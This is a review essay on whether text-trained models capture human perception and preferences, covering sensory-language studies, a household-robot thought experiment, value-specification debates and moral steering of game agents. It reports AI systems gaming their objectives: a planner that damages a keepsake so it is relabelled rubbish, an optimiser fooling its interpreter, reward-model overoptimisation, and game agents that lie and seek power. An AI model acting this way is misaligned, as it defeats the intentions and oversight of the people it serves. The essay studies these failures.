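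Every model differed from people on at least 10 of the 12 measures, though the differences were fairly small. Gemini models used more sensory language than people on most measures, while most Llama, OLMo, Phi and Qwen models used less. None of these models has a body, so the lack of one can't explain why they differed from people in opposite directions.

Hicke and colleagues suspected that human feedback was part of the reason. In a large set of preference labels that Anthropic published in 2022, the replies that raters rejected contained more language about sight, touch and movement than the replies they preferred. The preferred replies contained more about sensations inside the body, and there was no clear difference for taste or hearing. Models tended to underuse the kinds of sensory language that raters had discouraged. Those raters were judging an assistant's replies and may have had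 nothing against vivid description in a story, but a model trained on their labels could still learn to avoid it everywhere.

### Colour, pitch and flavour

Text preserves some of the structure of perception. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared the positions of 18 colour words inside three text-only models with a standard colour map, where the distance between two colours reflects how different they look. In both the map and the model BERT, for example, violet was close to purple, lavender and pink, and far from olive and grey.

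The match was weak but better than chance. For words in ordinary sentences, BERT's best rank correlation was 0.26, which means that its judgement of which of two pairs of colours was more alike matched the map about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best correlation from counting neighbouring words was 0.17. The models grouped similar colours together but did not consistently order them correctly within a group.

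In a second test, Abdou and colleagues fitted a formula that used the models' word vectors to predict the positions of 330 colour samples on the map. The adjusted share of variation it explained was about 0.76 for BERT and 0.70 to 0.72 for word counts. These results look much better than those of the first test, but each sample's vector was an average of the vectors for the names that 51 people had given it. If half of them called a sample blue and half called it green, its vector fell between the vectors for those two words. Human colour naming therefore supplied part of the structure that the test was meant to find in the models.

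In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues showed GPT-3 and two later chat models three rated examples, then asked them how similar pairs of stimuli are. These are the highest correlations with human data for each kind of stimulus.

| Stimulus | Best correlation |
|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 0.89 |
| Colour | 0.89 |
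| Spoken consonants | 0.57 |
| Taste | 0.54 |
| Sound of different instruments | 0.42 |

The high scores partly reflect arithmetic. The loudness test used eight tones between 71.1 and 74.6 decibels, and a model can find the closest two by subtraction. The colour test identified colours by the numerical codes that web designers use. In the pitch test, the models treated notes an octave apart as especially similar, as Western listeners do. They could have learned this from music textbooks, and GPT-4 mentioned octaves and frequency ratios when asked to justify its answers. The models did much worse on flavours and instruments, which are harder to reduce to numbers.

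The score for consonants is better than it looks, because people's own judgments were not very consistent. The taste data recorded how often people mistook one of ten flavours, such as salt, sugar and bitter quinine, for another. A model could learn from text that people rarely confuse sugar with quinine, but the test did not cover which of the two they prefer.

GPT-4, the only one of the three models also trained on images, improved on the others' average by 0.15 for colour and by 0.16 for both pitch and taste. Images are unlikely to explain an improvement in taste, so Marjieh and colleagues attribute the gains to better text. The language of the prompt also affected how GPT-4 divided up colours. When asked in Russian, which has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, it assigned 33 samples to the light word and 18 to the dark one, compared with 26 and 29 for Russian speakers.

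### Whether text and image models converge

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, they come to represent the world in the same way, even when trained on different kinds of data. If it were true, a good enough text-only model would represent the world in much the same way as a model trained on photographs, and the lack of pictures would matter less as models improved.

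Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures. For each one, they found the ten most similar pictures according to an image model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, and counted how many items appeared in both lists. The overlap was larger for better language models.

In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues repeated the test with far larger collections. The overlap between an image model and a text-only base model fell from 13.5 per cent with 1,024 items to 0.8 per cent with 15 million. Overlap between two image models or two language models stayed between about 35 and 62 per cent in the large collections. In a small collection, both kinds of model may match a car with the only other car. With millions of items to choose from, the image model finds a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption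 about the same make.

When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 per cent of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. Text and image models therefore agree about broad categories, but much less about fine distinctions. Longer captions narrowed the gap, but extra description made little difference beyond 100 to 250 words. Among the newest language models, higher scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge also no longer came with closer agreement with the image model.

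*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reached a different conclusion about what the models share. After a correction for chance similarities, measures of overall similarity no longer rose with model size, but agreement about which items are close neighbours still did. In the most recent contribution, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues argue that closeness is not what matters. They linked all the items in a collection by the shortest possible network and compared the links that different models produced. More capable models agreed more about these links too, even though the links span the whole collection. When the links' lengths also had to match, agreement fell and its rise with capability flattened out.

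Text and image models converge on which things belong together, but much less on how far apart they are. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) similarly reports that people's similarity judgments from pictures and from language share much of their structure. A text-only model may well place silk near velvet and gravel near sandpaper. But someone choosing between two bedsheets needs to know how much rougher one is than the other, and text is a weaker source for that.

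### What people born blind know

People who have never seen must learn about colour without looking at it, which makes them a useful comparison. *Elephant or hippo?* (2019), a report from the British optometrists' association AOP, describes a study in which 20 blind and 20 sighted adults ordered animals by size and height and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups mostly agreed, for example that dolphins were shaped like sharks and that sloths had a texture like grizzly bears, but they differed about colour.

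The researchers concluded from this pattern that blind people "infer animal appearance from linguistic communication", as Medical Xpress' *Flamingoes, elephants and sharks* (2019) reports. Someone who learns that a sloth is a mammal can guess that it has fur, but not what colour the fur is. The pattern would be odd if blind people simply remembered descriptions, because a colour is easy to put into words, as in "flamingos are pink", and few people ever mention the texture of a sloth.

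Blind people can also reason well about colour. The National Eye Institute's *Blind people can't see color but understand it the same way* (2021) describes a study from the same Johns Hopkins University laboratory in which people born blind understood why two bananas are likely to be the same colour. The study suggests that language can supply much of a person's understanding of colour, contrary to a common view, which comes from John Locke, that a blind person could memorise the colours of things but would lack any deeper understanding.

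These results show that a person can learn a good deal about one missing sense from other people's words. They are weaker evidence about a text-only model, which has no other senses to relate those words to. A blind person who hears that bears are furry has probably stroked a dog, and one who hears that red is a warm colour has felt heat. Blind people also learn through conversation, and can ask about things that both speakers are touching.

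### Taste, pain, comfort and beauty

A waiter who has never drunk wine can learn which bottles customers reorder, which they send back, and what they say about both. After a few years, the waiter might recommend wine very successfully, knowing what other people prefer without knowing how the wine tastes. Models could learn people's preferences in the same way, since they have access to far more complaints and recommendations than any waiter.

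The studies in this section come close to testing this, but mostly stop short of it.

| Subject | What the studies measured | What they left untested |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | How strongly people associate words with taste, and which flavours they confuse | Which of two foods people would rather eat |
| Pain | How strongly people associate words with sensations inside the body, and how bad the things named are | Which of two pains people would accept to avoid the other |
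| Comfort | How strongly people associate words with touch and movement | Which chair, bed or room temperature suits them |
| Beauty | How alike colours look, and which pictures or captions models treat as similar | Which colours, views or buildings people find beautiful |

Lemon and chocolate can both score high for taste even though most children prefer chocolate, so a low correlation on the sensory ratings is not evidence that a model misjudges what people like. The valence ratings are more relevant to preference, and GPT-3.5 did well on them without having been trained on images. But they apply only to single words. A model could rate "pain" as very bad and "medicine" as fairly good without having learned how much pain people will put up with for a treatment that works.

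Text probably contains enough preference information for ordinary choices. Thousands of people have written that burnt toast is bitter and that new shoes can hurt. The models that ranked a sour apple above a detergent capsule in the ETHICS scenarios had learned from text like this.

First-hand experience is more useful when nobody has written about the case. A cook who wonders whether miso would improve a caramel sauce can imagine the combination or taste it, while a text-only model has to work from what people have written about other salty sweets. Writers also use the same words for sensations of very different strength, so "agony" can describe a stubbed toe or a kidney stone. Readers who have had a few injuries can judge the difference from context and memory, but a model has only the context. Comfort may be even harder for a model to judge because it often depends on movement, such as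 lifting a heavy pan with arthritic hands. Models did worst on ratings of bodily action, although those ratings did not cover discomfort.

None of these tests could show whether a model knows what an experience is like. Even a perfect match with people's ratings would show only that the model can answer as people do. The blind adults could say a great deal about colour though they had never seen it. Lacking an experience matters for predicting choices only where having it would change the prediction.

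Researchers could look for such cases by describing unfamiliar foods to a text-only base model, having it predict which ones people will prefer, and comparing its predictions with the choices people make after tasting them. They could also ask people born without a sense of smell to make the same predictions from the same descriptions. If those people did much better than the model, a likely reason would be their other senses or their experience of eating. If they did no better, the descriptions probably lacked the necessary information.

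## Applying preferences learned from text to the world

Most of the tests so far ended with an answer in words. A robot, or a program that runs someone's household accounts, has to connect words to particular objects, people and events before it can act. When it acts, a mistake that would never show in an answer can do damage.

### From a word to an action

Suppose Marta, a widow, tells her household robot to clear the kitchen without throwing away anything she would want to keep. The robot's camera system supplies a description of each object. A language model judges from the description whether Marta would want to keep it, and a planner looks for the sequence of actions that scores best on those judgments. The model has learned from letters, novels and forum posts that people treasure the belongings of someone they loved. The robot could still make a mistake at three points.

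1. **Recognising a case.** On the fridge is a shopping list in her late husband's handwriting. If the camera supplies the words "old shopping list", the model will call it rubbish, which is a sensible judgment of a poor description.
2. **Extending the word.** The robot's memory is nearly full, partly because it still holds scans of the flat from when her husband was alive, with his coat on its hook. Hardly anyone has written about whether such scans are keepsakes, so the model has to work from what people say about photographs and letters.
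3. **Keeping the meaning fixed.** The planner tries many plans and keeps whatever scores well. In one of them the robot spills water on the list, the camera reports "wet scrap of paper", and the model agrees that nobody would want to keep it.

### Recognising a case

A model can learn from text alone that a man crying in the shower may need help. In *Vision Language Models as Values Detectors*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) tested whether models can identify such things in pictures. They generated 12 images of domestic scenes, such as a child drawing on a wall and a pot boiling over, and had 14 researchers and professors name the relevant element in each. Five models that accept both images and text then did the same, three times per image. A model's answer counted as correct if it matched the most common human answer.

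The best model, LLaVA 34B, matched 42 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o matched 33 per cent of the time. However, the differences between models were small enough to be due to chance. When the picture showed the man in the shower, one answer stressed the importance of keeping the bathroom clean.

These scores probably make the models look worse than they were. People often disagreed. For a picture of a dog being sick on a carpet, only five of the 14 people gave the most common answer, concern for the dog. In about 30 per cent of the mismatches, the model's answer was arguably better than the human one. For example, most people shown a woman who had slipped in the bathroom just mentioned the woman, while most models' answers expressed concern for her health. But in another 29 per cent of mismatches the model answered "none" where most people had picked something out, an error that would worry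 Marta more. The models date from May 2024. Abbo and Belpaeme expected better prompts and training on similar scenes to help, but they tried neither, so their study doesn't show how much extra data would be needed to close the gap.

A model has to recognize even finer differences when its score serves as a robot's reward. *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* (Adeniji, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used a model trained on captioned first-person videos. The model scores how well an instruction such as "pick up the mug" describes the change between the first camera image and the current one. The score should rise steadily while a robot does a task correctly, but in recordings of successful attempts it fluctuated, as did the scores of two other models.

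Adeniji and colleagues concluded that a robot trained directly on such a noisy score was unlikely to learn reliably. They used the score only in a preparatory stage, in which the robot explored a simulated table-top. The language score had a tenth of the weight in that stage, and a reward for novelty had the rest. The robot then learned each task from a hand-written reward based on the simulator's exact state. Robots prepared this way learned faster than robots that started from nothing, and at least about as fast as robots that had explored for novelty alone. Language gave the robot some idea of what was worth doing with the objects, but the researchers still had to define success by hand.

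A few examples from the owner can supply missing information about one household's habits. TidyBot, which Jimmy Wu and colleagues presented in 2023, put household objects away as a particular person would. The person gave a handful of examples, such as which shirts went in a drawer and which in a wardrobe. A text-only version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback turned these into a rule, such as light clothes in the drawer and dark ones in the wardrobe. When objects were described in text, the rules gave the right place for 91.2 per cent of new objects. The physical robot, which also had to recognise and grasp things, put away 85.0 per cent of objects in a separate test.

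No amount of general text could have supplied the rule about shirts, because another household might follow the opposite rule. Similarly, in the simulated homes, GPT-5.5 could seldom predict the order of a resident's tasks without logs of earlier episodes.

### Cases nobody has written about

Marta's old scans are an example of what de Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls the value generalization problem. People care about much more than they can show through their actions, so a machine has to predict the rest of their values from a limited sample. Text makes the sample larger. Marta may hope that the couple who bought her old house are happy there, and she can say so in a letter even though nothing else she does will ever show it.

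John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that it is hard even to say what the machine should be predicting. He models a person as an ideal reasoner who chooses the action *a* that makes

E[*u*(*X*) | *a*]

as large as possible. Here *X* is everything in the person's model of the world, *u* is how much they value each way things could be, and E is the average over what they think might happen. Most of *X* consists of latent variables, which are things the person infers and cannot observe directly, such as whether a friend is happy. Marta can see a smile, but what she values is the happiness.

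These variables are defined only inside the person's own model of the world, which may be crude or mistaken, yet the person wants them to actually be true, not just seem true. A machine that predicts the world better than Marta does will use a different model, which may contain nothing that corresponds to some of the things she values.

In Wentworth's main example, an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. A genocide is under way in one of the worlds, but few of the pictures show it. The person ranks a world lower only if mass graves have been on the news there, so the AI concludes that people prefer genocides to go unreported. Asking the person to rank the AI's possible actions instead doesn't solve the problem. They can't foresee all the consequences, their beliefs about the world may be wrong, and they may have no concept for the action, as people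 before modern science had none for genetic engineering.

A corpus contains many stories about forged letters, flattering courtiers and spouses who only pretend to be content, and readers are plainly meant to mind the deception. A model could learn from these stories that Marta would object if the robot lost her husband's list and replaced it with a perfect copy, even if she never found out. Her behaviour could not have revealed this, since she would treat the copy exactly as she had treated the original. But the robot would still have to work out which piece of paper is the original.

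Wentworth's hardest case is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a helpful machine should do. One commenter replied that people often discover that something they cared about isn't real, and have views about how to go on afterwards. On this view, the machine should learn which ways of adjusting people would endorse, rather than impose its own translation of their values. Written reflection would be more useful under this approach, because people who stopped believing in a religion or a theory have often described what they decided still mattered.

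### Whether a word keeps its meaning

Armstrong, who had used GPT-3 to infer motives from descriptions of behaviour, worried that the method worked only with words. He thought an AI's excellent textual grasp of "ensure human flourishing" would do little good if the AI didn't mean what people mean by "human" and "flourishing".

One commenter thought this was barely a problem because text already reflects the world. "Dogs are mammals" is more common in writing than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals, so a good enough model of text will have learned about dogs. The evidence on colour and categories broadly supports this view, though text sometimes misrepresents the world, as with "green banana".

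Armstrong answered that an accurate picture of the world would not be enough, because a system that pursues a goal stated in words is under pressure to change what the words mean. Flourishing, for example, is much easier to bring about if the word can come to mean something less demanding. The commenter replied that this happens only if the part of the system that pursues the goal also controls the part that interprets it, and that a language model used as the interpreter has no incentive to shift meanings. Armstrong responded that a separate pursuer could manipulate or fool the interpreter instead.

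In Marta's kitchen, the planner and the language model are separate. The planner never alters the model, and the model's concept of a keepsake stays the same throughout. The model still fails on the wet list because the planner can change what the camera sees.

This happens if a planner searches widely enough, even if it has no wish to deceive. Suppose that the model scores 999 plans in 1,000 as Marta would, but scores the remaining one, which is disastrous, above every good plan. If the errors are independent, the chance that the plan the planner ranks highest is a disaster rises with the number of plans it compares.

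| Plans compared | Chance that the top-scoring plan is a disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

Real errors are not independent, and many would be harmless. Still, a test on ordinary plans would measure this model's accuracy at 99.9 per cent and not reveal the result in the bottom row.

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect with reward models for text. They let one large reward model stand in for people's true preferences, and trained smaller ones to imitate it from its comparisons of replies. When they selected replies that scored higher and higher on an imitation, the true score typically rose and then fell. For the best of *n* replies, the true score fitted the curve

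*d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far the selected replies have moved from the ones the language model would normally give, and α and β are constants for each imitation. The curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, and beyond that point further selection makes the replies worse. Larger imitations and more comparisons gave better results. Extra preference data therefore raised the amount of optimisation that a score could bear, without making it safe to optimise indefinitely.

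### Knowing and caring

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes a device that optimises without limit for whatever outcome its user specifies. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, and he asks for her to be as far as possible from its centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless the device shares all the criteria by which the user would judge the result.

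Rob Bensinger, later a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2013 that greater intelligence would not remove the danger. A superintelligent machine would understand the wish better than the person who made it, but might have no reason to act on that understanding. Its programmers have to write its first goals before it is intelligent enough to advise them. If they get those goals wrong, the machine will later understand the mistake but keep pursuing the same goals.

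In October 2023, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that chat models had dealt with much of the problem of specifying human values, as MIRI had once described it. He distinguished a machine that merely understands human values, and might lie or stay silent about them, from an explicit function that anyone can consult to find out how good an outcome is. MIRI's researchers had expected such a function to be hard to specify. Barnett thought GPT-4 was close to being one, at least for outcomes described in text, because it told good from bad nearly as well as an average person and people could see its answers. It also generally did what its users meant. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected AI never to understand them.

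Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He said the hard part was getting the right target into a machine's preferences rather than its predictions, and that the complexity of human values made this harder because more had to go right. In May 2024 he added a note to the old story saying that this was its point.

Another participant suggested that the complexity might matter less now, because a very short program could tell a machine to ask GPT what is good. A sceptic answered that a program to call a random phone number and ask whoever answers would be just as short, and nobody thinks it would solve alignment. Defenders said that the stranger would be slow and know nothing about the situation, whereas a language model built into the machine could use all the information the machine had.

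Others asked how anyone could tell that GPT-4 only predicts people's preferences and has none of its own. One commenter was willing to grant that current models care about what people want, but he saw the difficulty as making this robust to new situations, competing goals and far heavier optimisation.

A year after publishing *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett called his wording careless but kept his view. He wrote that many people around 2015 had expected an AI to follow its stated goal so literally that the results would be ruinous, and that language models do not usually behave that way.

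Much of this dispute is about who predicted what, but the two sides also rely on different evidence. Barnett's comes from ordinary requests, where a model weighs a few options that a person might have thought of. Yudkowsky is concerned with a far more capable system searching for the best outcome it can find. The same model could pass in the top row of the table above and fail in the bottom row. GPT-4 is also a chat model, so its good judgment doesn't show what it learned from text alone. How close that judgment came to an average person's depends on the test, as the reworded moral scenarios showed for GPT-4o-mini, its smaller successor.

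One participant thought a robot built between 2024 and 2029 would show that a substantial part of the problem had been solved if it cleaned a room to its owner's satisfaction, broke no vases, respected basic moral norms and let the owner shut it down. Such a robot would show that a machine could recognise keepsakes and extend the idea to ordinary new cases. It would be weaker evidence about heavy optimisation, because cleaning a room well doesn't require searching through thousands of strange plans.

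### Acting on judgments in stories and games

Agents in text-based games don't need a camera, so researchers can use these games to test whether a moral judgment changes what an agent does. *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), by Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of Georgia Tech, describes an early system of this kind that learned from stories. One program gathered many people's accounts of an everyday event and combined them into a map of what normally happens and in what order. A second program, Quixote, turned the map into rewards for behaving like the protagonist. An agent told to fetch a prescription as fast as possible might otherwise learn to rob the pharmacy, but Quixote rewards it for queuing and paying.

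Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Learning From Stories*, tested Quixote in a simulated bank robbery. They paid crowdworkers to write the stories, and *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) points out that this kept the method expensive. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) notes that stories may also lack the detail needed for tasks like driving a car. For example, someone describing a trip to the pharmacy will not mention how hard they braked.

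The American children's comic *Goofus & Gallant* provides examples of behaviour that are already labelled, because Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well. Classifiers built on text-only models learned to tell the two kinds of behaviour apart with up to 90 per cent accuracy. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) used one of these classifiers to steer agents in three small text worlds. In one world, a superhero can get information about a robbery by beating an informant or, more slowly, by doing him a favour. An agent trained only on the task tended to use violence, but two of the three steered agents almost always took the peaceful route.

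The steering depended on how the actions were worded. Crowdworkers had written three descriptions of each action, and with one set the agent went back to mixing peaceful and violent acts. Averaged over the descriptions, the classifier leaned towards approving of "annoy teammates" and "shoot robbers" and disapproving of "go south".

Another world showed that approval of an action may not be enough to make an agent take it. A post-office clerk earns points for stamping forms and misses out on some by stopping to help a customer. Two of the steering methods multiplied the points for an action by the classifier's approval of it. Helping earned no points, so the result was zero even when the classifier approved, and these agents hardly ever helped. The third method applied the approval directly to the choice of action. That agent helped much more often, but earned only about 40 per cent of the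 highest score.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, ran a much larger test on 25 commercial adventure games from the 1980s. Annotators spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines of the games' code, marking every morally significant action a player could take and rating its severity from 1 to 3. On expert players' routes, 17.2 per cent of the actions that the games rewarded were immoral.

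The agent used GPT-2, a text-only model further trained on records of people playing other games, to suggest actions, and learned by trial and error which ones earned points. A second text-only model, RoBERTa, classified actions as immoral or not after training on the everyday moral judgments in the ETHICS dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues used this classifier in two ways. The first ranked any action flagged as immoral so low that the agent almost never chose it, and the second subtracted half a point for each such action. They then repeated both with the annotators' labels in place of the classifier. They measured harm as the total severity of what the agent did to others in one session.

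| Source of judgments | Use of judgments | Harm | Share of available points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Classifier | Subtract half a point | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Classifier | Block the action | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Annotators | Subtract half a point | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Annotators | Block the action | 0.13 | 3.52% |

Blocking the actions the classifier flagged cut harm by 39 per cent and barely reduced scores, although harm rose in three of the 25 games. Most of the remaining harm came from the classifier's failure to recognise harmful actions, since using the annotators' labels instead nearly eliminated it. The classifier was right only 63.4 per cent of the time on a hard set of moral questions. It also received only the action, in the form "I take the lamp.", and not the scene, so it could not distinguish taking a lamp found in a ruin from taking a neighbour's.

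The fourth row shows a different problem. The penalties there were based on the annotators' own judgments, but the agent still did ten times as much harm as when those judgments blocked its actions. It could learn to avoid a penalty only by incurring it, and some harmful acts probably earned enough points to outweigh the penalty.

All these agents earned less than 4 per cent of the available points, so they may have missed many of the harder dilemmas. In 2023, Alexander Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games in which an agent picks from a list of options, which lets it get much further. Language models labelled the harmful acts in the games more accurately than crowdworkers did, which removed the need for months of annotation by hand. Agents trained to score points still tended to lie and seek power. Steering them with a language model's moral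 judgments reduced the conflict between winning and behaving well, but did not remove it.
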